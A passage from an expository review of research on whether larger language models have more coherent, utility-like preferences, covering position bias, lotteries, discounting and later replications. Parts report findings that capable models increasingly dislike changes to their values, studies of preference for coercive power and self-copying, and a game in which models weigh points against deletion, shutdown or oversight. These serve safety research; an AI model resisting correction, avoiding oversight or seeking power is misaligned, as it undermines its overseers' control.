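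Mazeika and colleagues argue that this treatment is correct because models use position to express indifference. The instructions require an answer of A or B, so a model with no preference can express that by always answering A. In their main example, GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, and answers A in both orders. At $10,000 it picks the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it picks the car in both. GPT-4o therefore chooses by letter only when the options are close in value.

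The researchers offer two other pieces of evidence. When GPT-4o has no firm preference, it tends to favor the letter A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, strongly favors B. This consistency suggests that each model has a default answer. Across a wide range of models, the fitted utilities also predict left-out choices markedly better when the researchers average the two orders. Without averaging, a model that always answers A appears to have a firm preference for whichever outcome came first. These false preferences follow no ranking, so they make the fit less accurate.

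The improvement shows that averaging removes noise, but it is weak evidence that the noise reflected indifference, because averaging would help just as much if models simply tended to favor one letter. If GPT-4o slightly preferred the car to $3,000 but also had a tendency to favor A that outweighed small preferences, it would answer A in both orders at $3,000 and choose consistently at $1,000 and $10,000, as it did.

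A smaller change in the money would be more informative. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose the money in both orders when offered $3,100. If it kept answering A, either its habit of answering A would be outweighing a small preference, or it would have no preference over a range of prices. The example's only other amounts are $1,000 and $10,000, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

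Position bias also affects how to interpret the scale trend. The researchers note that order effects become rarer in larger models, citing the plot of average confidence. Always giving the same letter produces an even split, which counts as 50% confidence, so strong position bias automatically lowers a model's score for decisiveness. For example, GPT-4o could average 90.3% by having a firm preference on about 81% of pairs and always giving the same letter on the other 19%. If a weaker model always gave the same letter on 80% of pairs and had a firm preference on the rest, its average confidence would be 60%, about the same as the coin flipper's.

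The rise in decisiveness is therefore at least partly a decline in position bias. Position bias may express indifference, in which case weaker models have preferences between fewer outcomes, or it may be a habit, in which case they may just be worse at answering this kind of question. The study's detailed examples come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both near the top of the capability range, where the indifference explanation is most plausible. It is less plausible for a small model that answers A whether option B is a kayak or an asteroid impact.

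### Forced choice and incomplete preferences

The requirement to answer A or B is another problem for the claim about completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences, like the person torn between law and music, has no way to report this. Its averaged answers look like indifference if it picks at random or always picks the same letter, and like a firm preference if it settles on one option for some unrelated reason.

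Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might not decide between every pair of outcomes, which would leave gaps in the preference graph. But their method cannot find such gaps, because every question they ask produces an entry in the graph. Decisiveness is also a poor measure of completeness as decision theorists define it, because an agent that was exactly indifferent among all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but the lowest possible confidence.

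The results are better evidence for transitivity than for completeness. A model with many cycles would have scored badly on both the cycle measure and the fit, so those tests could have counted against coherence. The completeness test checked only whether larger models were more decisive, so it could not have shown that their preferences were incomplete. Because the coherence thesis also requires completeness, the results support it less strongly.

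Each option is also ambiguous, because it describes a state of the world by a single fact and leaves the model to assume the rest. The researchers give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured. It might assign little utility to news of a cure, even if it cared about the disease as much as other models do. They report finding little distortion of this kind in practice. Such distortion should affect comparisons of different models' values more than measurements of one model's coherence, since a model could misunderstand a question and still answer consistently.

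### The robustness checks

If small changes to the questions had produced different rankings, the fitted utilities would have been of little interest. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by changing the questions in several ways and correlating the resulting mean utilities:

- They translated the questions from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
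- They reworded the question, for example by asking which choice the model would select.
- They replaced the labels A and B with others, such as 1 and 2 or Red and Blue.
- They placed the question after long, unrelated records of software engineering work.

The researchers report high correlations in all of these tests. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99, but changing the number of samples per question affected GPT-4o's utilities somewhat more. In the software test, they tracked the model's utilities for seven outcomes as it read more of the record, and found little drift.

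These results make it unlikely that the rankings depend on a particular phrasing or on the letters A and B. But a model that always put windfalls near the top and disasters near the bottom would produce a high correlation across 500 very different outcomes, even if it reshuffled everything in between. The researchers compared their correlations with those of randomly generated utilities, which are an easy baseline to beat because they don't consistently place even an asteroid impact near the bottom.

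In another experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are close political allies, had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The method can therefore detect large differences in values. But since a single instruction can replace one set of utilities with another, utilities fitted without one describe the model only in its default role.

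The main limit of the robustness checks is that the researchers ran them mostly on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Even GPT-4o-mini has the sixth-highest MMLU score of the 21 models in the study, above a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The checks therefore support the claim that some capable models have stable preferences in this kind of questionnaire. But the scale trend also depends on the low scores of the weak models, which a different prompt might have raised. If a one-billion-parameter model answered a simpler question much more consistently, part of the trend would reflect how well the models coped with the original wording.

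## Do larger models act more like expected-utility maximizers?

A model can rank guaranteed outcomes without any preference cycles and still choose inconsistently among gambles. To check for this, Mazeika and colleagues asked each model to compare lotteries, such as one with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, with other options. They fitted a utility to each lottery, as they had for the guaranteed outcomes, and then calculated the lottery's expected utility from the fitted utilities of its possible outcomes. For an expected-utility maximizer, the two values should match.

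Suppose a model's fitted utilities are 1.2 for a kayak and 0.2 for a coffee mug. A coin flip between them has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. If the model's choices give the coin flip itself a fitted utility of 0.9, the error is 0.2. The researchers averaged the absolute errors over all the lotteries.

For explicit lotteries, the average error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.874, one of the strongest trends in the study. The researchers also tested implicit lotteries, in which the model has to supply the probabilities. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election is in effect a lottery over the possible Democratic winners, so its utility should equal the probability-weighted average of theirs. The correlation for implicit lotteries was weaker, at −0.676. A linear relationship with MMLU score accounts for about 76% of the variation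 in error for explicit lotteries and 46% for implicit ones.

Mazeika and colleagues take the implicit-lottery results as a sign that larger models do more than plug stated probabilities into a formula. But the strength of that evidence depends on how much the outcomes differ in utility. If a model gave every Democratic candidate a utility between 0.8 and 1.0, every weighted average would also fall in that range, so the model could have a small error even without any information about the candidates' chances.

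The plot for explicit lotteries covers average errors from about 0.3 to 1.0. Fitted utilities on the same scale run from about −3 to 3, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1. If so, a model that answered at random would have an average error of about 0.98 on even-odds lotteries. The weakest models may therefore have done little better than chance, and part of the trend is probably the same decline in noise that improved the fit of the utility function.

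### Why gambles are a harder test than cycles

Transitivity concerns only the order of the options. A coin flip between the kayak and the mug could rank just below the kayak or just above the mug without creating a cycle. Expected utility theory requires the coin flip's utility to be exactly halfway between theirs.

The lottery test is also demanding because its scale comes from how much the language model's answers vary, which is unrelated to gambles. The Thurstonian model puts the kayak one unit above the mug because the language model picks it about 84% of the time, but lotteries may require a different spacing. For example, a person might choose $1,000 over $999 every time, which would put the two far apart on this scale, yet treat them as nearly equal in any gamble. A true expected-utility maximizer could therefore do badly on this test. Since the fitting method did not force the scale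 to match how models value lotteries, the closer match in larger models is better evidence for the coherence thesis than the decline in cycles.

A model could also produce low errors without using the probabilities at all. If it judged a coin flip by blending its impressions of the two prizes, it would rate the gamble about midway between them. Lotteries with lopsided odds, such as 5% and 95%, would show whether a model was doing this. The concern is realistic because *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models chose almost rationally when they reasoned step by step, but chose noisily and sometimes ignored probabilities when they did not. Mazeika and colleagues told their models to reply with a single letter, so the models could not write out their reasoning.

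### The missing test of independence

The lottery test does not directly check the independence axiom, the condition that most distinguishes expected utility from other theories of choice. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The Allais choices violate it. In the version in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), people stop favoring the sure prize when both options are mixed with a 75% chance of winning nothing.

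A low average error does not rule out such choices. An agent that likes certainty might value every gamble at 0.1 less than its expected utility. Its average error would be 0.1, well below the errors on the study's plot. But it would turn down a gamble worth 0.05 more than a sure prize, then reverse that choice once both options were gambles, because it would undervalue both by the same amount.

A direct test would have to allow for noise. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that random errors can produce the Allais pattern even in an agent with expected-utility preferences. Suppose such an agent prefers the sure prize by one standard deviation of noise, so it picks that prize 84% of the time. Cutting both probabilities of winning to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so the agent picks the scaled-down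 version of the sure prize only about 60% of the time. It will show the Allais reversal in about 34% of paired choices and the opposite reversal in only about 10%, so an experimenter who ignored noise would wrongly conclude that it violates independence.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests independence in language models by adding a common lottery to both options and counting how often the preference stays the same. But the researchers told the models to maximize money in this test, which gives each question a correct answer. The score therefore reflects how well a model follows an instruction and does arithmetic, and reveals little about whether the model's own preferences satisfy independence.

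*Revealed Rationality* describes a more complete test for choices about money, in which a model repeatedly buys assets that pay out in different circumstances, at prices the experimenter varies. The model passes if all its purchases can be explained by a single set of probabilities and a single utility function in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. If it passes, no further test of the same data could show a violation of that standard. The lottery error has no passing threshold, so it can show that larger models come closer to expected-utility maximization but not that any of them has reached it.

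### Means, ends and open-ended choices

Omohundro's warnings depend on agents wanting some things as means to others, like the chess robot that wants resources because they help it win. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this in 20 small Markov processes, which are chains of events with a fixed probability for each step. Each process had two starting states and two final states. In one of them, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not:

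| Starting state | Bob gets the promotion | Bob burns out and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bob works hard | 70% | 30% |
| Bob does not work for it | 20% | 80% |

If a model gives the promotion a value of 1 and burnout a value of 0, it should value working hard at 0.7 and not working at 0.2. The researchers chose the values for promotion and burnout that best fit the model's utilities for all four states, then measured how far those utilities still were from the prediction. This error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.556.

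As a control, the researchers repeated the calculation with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The errors were much larger, and their correlation with MMLU score was only 0.134. Having two adjustable values for each process therefore does not fully explain the low errors with realistic probabilities.

But the control does not show that models value hard work because it leads to promotion. People generally approve of both, and a model could have learned the two attitudes separately from human writing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell the model that Bob's company promotes people at random, and check whether it then values hard work less. A model that valued hard work only as a means to promotion should become indifferent to it, or even dislike it.

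Another experiment replaced lettered options with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The researchers checked whether the model's answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The share of such answers rose with MMLU score, with a correlation of 0.873, and was just over 60% for the largest models.

This result matters because the utilities predicted answers in a format that wasn't used to estimate them. If they had only described a habit of answering A-or-B questions, they should have predicted these answers poorly. A score of 60% is also well above chance if each question has many possible answers. Still, the largest models named something other than their top option almost 40% of the time. Some of these misses may have been near ties, which the score counts the same as a choice of the worst option.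 The test also measures only stated preferences, since no painting was at risk. And a model might name a famous painting in both formats because people write about it most.

A smaller result hints at how closely the utilities and the open-ended answers are linked. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, a panel of imaginary Americans with census-based profiles. The model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% afterward. They describe the tendency as mostly preserved, although it fell by almost a fifth.

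### Discounting, value change and power

The same study reports several trends that fit the earlier predictions less well. In the table, the expectations for discounting come from the coherence argument, and the others come from Omohundro's claims that powerful systems will protect their goals and gather resources. All of these expectations are based on the assumption that the predicted behavior should already increase with capability in current models.

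| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a hyperbolic discounting curve | −0.576 | Up |
| Error of an exponential discounting curve | 0.093 | Down |
| Acceptance of changes to its values | −0.640 | Down |
| Liking for non-coercive power | 0.120 | Up |
| Liking for coercive power | −0.636 | Up |

Discounting means giving less weight to rewards that arrive later. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or some other amount after a delay of one to 60 months, and estimated the later amount that each model treated as equal to $1,000 now. Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same percentage each month. Under hyperbolic discounting, it falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple version values an amount due in t months at:

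amount / (1 + kt)

Here k sets how impatient the agent is. With k at 0.1, $1,100 in two months is worth about $917 now, so the agent takes $1,000 today instead. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $455 and the $1,100 about $458, so the agent prefers to wait for the $1,100. When the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again. It might therefore pay a dollar in advance to swap the smaller payment for the larger one, and another dollar later to swap back.

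An exponential discounter doesn't have this problem, because only the gap between the two dates affects its choice. If the coherence argument is right, more capable models should therefore shift toward exponential discounting, but the hyperbolic curve fitted better in more capable models. The paper's text also reports that the exponential curve fitted worse, although the correlation of 0.093 is close to zero. Humans also tend to discount hyperbolically, so larger models may just be imitating people more accurately.

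Hyperbolic discounting is weaker evidence against the coherence thesis than it may seem. The researchers excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent discount curve. Every question also included an immediate payment, so they never observed a model reversing its preference as the payments drew closer. A hyperbolic curve can also be reasonable for an agent that doesn't know how reliable the payer is. A payer who has lasted a year is probably more reliable than average, so each further month of delay adds less risk.

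The result on value change fits Omohundro's forecast best. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and checked whether the model disliked these futures more when its original preference was stronger. This pattern was stronger in more capable models. They say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

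Noise could also explain part of this trend. The measure is a correlation between the strength of a preference and the utility of reversing it. A model that answers almost at random would score close to zero, whatever its preferences about reversals. If all models had equally strong preferences against large reversals, the more capable ones would still get more negative scores because their answers are less noisy.

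The researchers rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and correlated the ratings with each model's utilities. Models' preference for non-coercive power was moderate and barely changed with capability. Their preference for coercive power, which depends on physical force, fell substantially as capability rose, although some capable models still scored high. Preference for outcomes in which AIs similar to the model copy themselves rose only slightly, with a correlation of 0.198, although the paper's main text describes it as increasing with scale.

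The fall in preference for coercive power goes against a simple reading of Omohundro's claim. A supporter could reply that developers train chat models to reject violence, and that a coherent agent may dislike coercion for its own sake, just as it may prefer a mug to $5,000. That is plausible, but it means the coherence thesis alone implies little about power. If training can reverse the expected trend in models' preferences, it could also have produced some of the trends that match the theory.

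### Risk attitudes in later models

Researchers in 2026 have looked more closely at how language models choose among gambles, mostly by measuring their attitudes to risk. Risk aversion about money is compatible with maximizing expected utility, since each extra dollar may be worth less than the one before. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the payoff. A 50% chance of $20 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24, the same as $5 for certain. This agent would choose a sure $6 over the gamble, even though the gamble pays $10 on average. A risk-neutral agent, whose utility is proportional to dollars, would choose the gamble.

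Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations, a measure of how much the return varies. They fitted this utility function to the choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β is the penalty for risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with values of β from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. With these values in the formula, Qwen would choose an investment with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35% over one with 8% and 20%, while Ministral would choose the safer one.

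The models also passed several tests of consistency. They always favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and eleven of the twelve gave transitive answers in at least 95% of the relevant cases. They did worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly inferior to the other two. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but it did for every model. That requirement, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

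On this test, the larger model did worse than the smaller one in the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-4o families. The score penalizes models with sharper preferences, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the scale trend reversed. The larger Llama and Qwen models had sharper preferences among the investments, so a disturbance of the same relative size lowered their scores more.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found a clearer trend across generations. They had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of a made-up currency and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. For OpenAI's full-size models, this rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the last figure still counts as risk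 neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a model that switches between 9 and 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. Newer and larger models also generally gave more stable answers when the researchers changed the wording or the order of the options.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes occur because newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number. The calculation gives the same result however someone phrases the question. Consistent with this, earlier models were closer to risk neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

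If this explanation is right, newer models come closer to expected-utility maximization in simple gambles because they apply a textbook method. This behavior satisfies the coherence thesis, which concerns only how agents act. But it is weak evidence about whether a model has stable values of its own, since the experimenter supplies the numbers. The explanation may also account for part of the 2025 lottery result, although outcomes such as a kayak or a coffee mug have no numerical values given for a model to average.

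The move toward risk neutrality was uneven. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models, and its answers depended more on how the question was presented. When the researchers raised the average payoff of a dollar gamble from $10 to $10 million, the share of that average that Opus 5 would give up for a guaranteed payment rose from about 5% to 15%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from zero to about 8%. Two less capable models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk neutral throughout. So the stronger models did not simply maximize expected dollars, although their caution could still be consistent with maximizing expected utility if their utility function had a suitable curve.

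Some models' attitudes to risk also depended on who would benefit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was indifferent at 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and at 7.76 when it chose for a human. A model that expects people to be more cautious could do this without being inconsistent. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate attitudes to risk from the value of each extra token, and they used only even odds. Their results therefore can't show whether models distort small probabilities or make Allais-type choices.

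Other work treats risk attitude as a stable trait that differs between models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's estimate of how risky a situation is from its response to that risk. Training can change the trait. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both targets.

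In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) propose such training as a safeguard. They argue that an AI with bad goals would tend to prefer low-risk, low-reward strategies if it were risk averse about resources. Such an AI could still maximize expected utility. If resources beyond a modest amount added little to its utility, it would prefer a guaranteed modest payment to a gamble on seizing far more.

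## Has the trend held on newer models and in other tests?

Mazeika and colleagues published their result in February 2025, and models released since then can be used to test whether the trend continued. Several groups have repeated the measurement. Others have looked for contradictions that random questions would rarely expose, or checked whether a model's fitted utilities predict its behavior outside the questionnaire.

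### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, ran the closest replication. They tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose between two tasks by writing A or B on the first line, then had to start the task it had chosen, so the researchers call these choices revealed preferences. In the 2025 study, models only had to say which outcome they preferred.

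One experiment used 200 questions in the style of Quora, a question-and-answer website, with 20 in each of ten categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Another used 180 assignments from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. The researchers took sets of three questions or tasks that a model had compared with one another, measured the share that formed a preference cycle, and compared this share with the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They did not use MMLU because many newer models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

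On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Six alternatives to the capability index gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. One of these, the model's release date, gave −0.69, so the trend could reflect newer training methods as easily as greater capability.

Position bias complicates this result. Given two equally attractive GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the one listed first 257 times as often as the second. The 2025 study averaged out this bias, but Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices. If a model is shown each pair once and always picks the first option, the random order makes its choices equivalent to coin flips, and about a quarter of the sets of three will form cycles.

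To see how much this mattered, the researchers left out every model that would pick the same position at least about 76% of the time between equally attractive options:

| Sample | Models | Correlation of cycles with capability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 | −0.65 |
| Quora, without strong position bias | 14 | −0.60 | −0.43 (not significant) |
| GDPval, without strong position bias | 13 | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.22 (not significant) |

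A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. On Quora, the ordinary correlation remained after filtering, but the rank correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). On GDPval, little of the trend remained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position bias may have inflated the GDPval result. They still consider the unfiltered figures more representative, because they regard cyclic preferences as incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent utilities.

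This position is reasonable if coherence is a property of outward behavior, as the coherence thesis holds. A trader who controlled the order of the options could exploit a model that always took the first one. But Mazeika and colleagues treat the same habit as a way of expressing indifference, and an agent that is indifferent among three options has no preference cycle. If they are right, the unfiltered 2026 figures include indifference that was counted as contradiction, whereas if Wang and colleagues are right, the averaging in the 2025 study hid some incoherence. Citing both studies without qualification therefore means interpreting position bias in two incompatible ways.

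Buchanan and Foster provide some evidence for the indifference reading. When they offered models two identical investments, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B almost always chose the one in the same position. They report that this bias appeared only when the investments were identical, so it had no effect on which investment the models chose. However, investments described by two numbers are easy to compare. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's bias was strong enough to override large differences between the options, which is hard to describe as indifference.

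The filtered GDPval result is also only weak evidence that the trend is absent. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to 0.35, which includes both zero and the full Quora trend. The filter removed the two least capable models, and a narrower range of capability makes any trend harder to detect.

The decisiveness results are less vulnerable to this problem, because Wang and colleagues calculated decisiveness from fitted preferences after subtracting the position bias. Decisiveness rose with capability on both Quora (0.51) and GDPval (0.55). More capable models therefore seem to have stronger preferences among tasks, although a strong preference can still be part of a cycle.

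Developers are unlikely to have trained some of those preferences into models deliberately. Models chose a shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. Developers have good reason to train models to do tedious work. Each choice in the experiment has a consequence, but the experiment can't establish whether that consequence matters to the model. A model that writes "B" and then does task B may just be following the instructions.

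### Has the measure reached its ceiling?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the 2025 fitting procedure on seven newer models. They used four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, people of various nationalities, or animals of various species, and adopting various government policies. This gave 28 sets of utilities, one for each model and kind of outcome. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and the worst set predicted 88.9%. GPT-4o's figure in the 2025 study was 92.0%.

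The smallest of the seven models, Qwen3.5 9B, has about nine billion parameters and averaged 93.6%, slightly better than the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 at 93.4%. The best, Qwen3.6 Plus, reached only 95.6%. These results show almost no sign that coherence depends on size.

The gradient claim is about capability, though, and a nine-billion-parameter model from 2026 may be as capable as a much larger one from 2024. If so, its high score fits the 2025 trend. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that the measure is close to its ceiling, so any reasonably competent model now scores about 94% and further gains in capability make no visible difference.

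Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes may also have been easier to rank than those of the 2025 study. Three of the four kinds of outcome involve a number of lives saved, so a model could be fairly consistent by preferring larger numbers. Average accuracy was 98.6% for religions but 92.1% for policies, which have no such number. The models also differed more on policies, from 88.9% for Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek V3.2 to 95.8% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, so there is still some room for improvement on harder questions.

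The results for preference cycles are similar. In Buchanan and Foster's test with investments, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 99.4% for transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a newer model, had the lowest score, 85.7%. Most models scored close to 100%, so the remaining differences may have little to do with capability.

A model can reach the ceiling of the measure without being fully coherent. A coarse nine-tier ranking, similar to the six-tier one described earlier, would give an accuracy of about 94.4%, the same as Zhou and Ackerman's average. To find out whether models are consistent within a tier, researchers have to ask about outcomes that differ only slightly.

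### Making an outcome slightly better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did this with outcomes from the 2025 study. They changed one feature of an outcome step by step to make a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. For example, a ladder about receiving a generator could run from a poor generator to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people reviewed them. The researchers then kept the 100 ladders whose order GPT-5.5 could reliably recover.

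They compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times. If a model prefers a poor generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. Its rate of choosing the generator should therefore never fall as the generator improves. Each model produced 3,000 such sequences of seven rates, one for each ladder and comparison statement. The researchers' main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of sequences without a single fall:

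| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not available |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not available |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | not tested |

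The average was 59.5%. When the researchers asked models to choose directly between two versions on the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders can't explain most of the failures. A model that prefers the excellent generator to the good one, the good one to a car, and the car to the excellent generator has a preference cycle. Such cycles would rarely appear in a random sample of three outcomes, because two of the three have to be nearly alike.

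Coherence did not rise steadily with size. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most coherent, whether or not it could reason before answering. Ministral 3B, with about three billion parameters, was as coherent as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model the more coherent of the two. GPT-5.4 is the only family they tested at three sizes.

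Reasoning usually helped more than model size. It raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score by 33 percentage points, putting it ahead of the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning on. The effect also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species but 39% on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce real disagreement about values in their training data.

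The test is strict, so it may overstate the failures. A sequence has six steps, and even a small fall at any one of them fails the whole sequence. If the steps were independent, a model that kept the right order at each step 92% of the time would pass only about 60% of sequences. That is close to the average result, so the result is compatible with the high accuracy in the other studies. Choices also tended to move in the right direction, with a separate statistical test finding a significant upward trend in 77.2% of sequences.

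The test is too lenient in one respect, because a flat sequence passes. A model that always chose the car, whatever the quality of the generator, would get a perfect score. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choice rates hardly changed from one end of the ladders to the other. It had the highest score for strict monotonicity with reasoning on, but also the lowest share of significant upward trends, at 58.0%.

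The GLM-4.5 base model, which was not trained as an assistant, is not a fair baseline either. The researchers scored it from its internal probabilities, which can show tiny drops, whereas 20 repeated answers at a temperature of 0 will often give identical rates. They also acknowledge that some neighboring versions may be too similar for models to tell apart.

These problems make it hard to say exactly how incoherent any one model is. The results still seriously challenge the claim that coherence rises with scale. The trend should be easiest to see where models have the most room to improve, but in these fine comparisons, where models were far from fully coherent, larger models had no consistent advantage.

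### Trade-offs in games and medical decisions

Another way to test preferences is to see whether a model trades one thing for another at a steady rate. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered eight models a choice of 1, 2 or 3 points in a game and told them to maximize their points. Taking 3 points brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or closer human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, taking 2 points earned the model free time. A model that prefers to avoid deletion should take the 3 points less often as the threat grows.

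The researchers tested eight models with six kinds of consequence and found a clear trade-off in five of the 48 cases, a weak one in 17 and none in 26. They conclude that current AI systems lack unified preference structures. There was no consistent trend from older to newer models. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to none of the six consequences and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to all of them, but GPT-5 responded to fewer than GPT-4o.

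But the lack of a trade-off is weak evidence of incoherence. Claude Opus 4.1 did not change its choices when the penalty was a loss of computing power. A coherent agent that cared about points and not about computing power would do the same, and the prompt had told the model to maximize points. The standard for a clear trade-off was also demanding. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points across the levels of capability restriction, but the researchers classed this as weak because the shift was not steady. With 50 answers at each level, chance alone could produce small reversals.

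Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested something closer to expected-utility maximization. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability that the patient had a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From these answers, they estimated how much weight each model put on avoiding a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral, choosing the weights that best explained its decisions.

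Suppose missing a disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and deferring costs 2. For a patient with a 20% chance of having the disease, ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and diagnosing it has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. An expected-utility maximizer with these costs would diagnose the disease. The researchers counted how often each model's decision matched the one that its own probabilities and estimated costs implied:

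| Model | Costs estimated from decisions | Costs the model reported | Own probability included in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some set of costs, but not with the costs they reported when asked. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on stated preferences, although answering a general question about costs is harder than choosing between two outcomes.

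The first column may also overstate how well the models weighed trade-offs. In some settings they deferred almost every time, so a low estimated aversion to deferring explains nearly all their decisions. Including a model's own probability in the prompt made its decisions more consistent, but it also raised its estimated aversion to deferring. If the model had a single utility function, reminding it of its own belief should not change that function.

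*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict outcomes in games. It used only the final round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for, so that a failure to think ahead could not explain wrong predictions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and environmental outcomes varied by game and model.

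### Do the preferences motivate anything?

If a model's utilities describe something like goals, a more valued prize might make it work harder. Zhou and Ackerman tested this after fitting the utilities of their seven models. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which prize each was written for.

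The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Their win rate was no higher when the two prizes differed more in utility. Entries written for a prize of saving 1,000 lives were no better than entries written for a competition with no stated prize.

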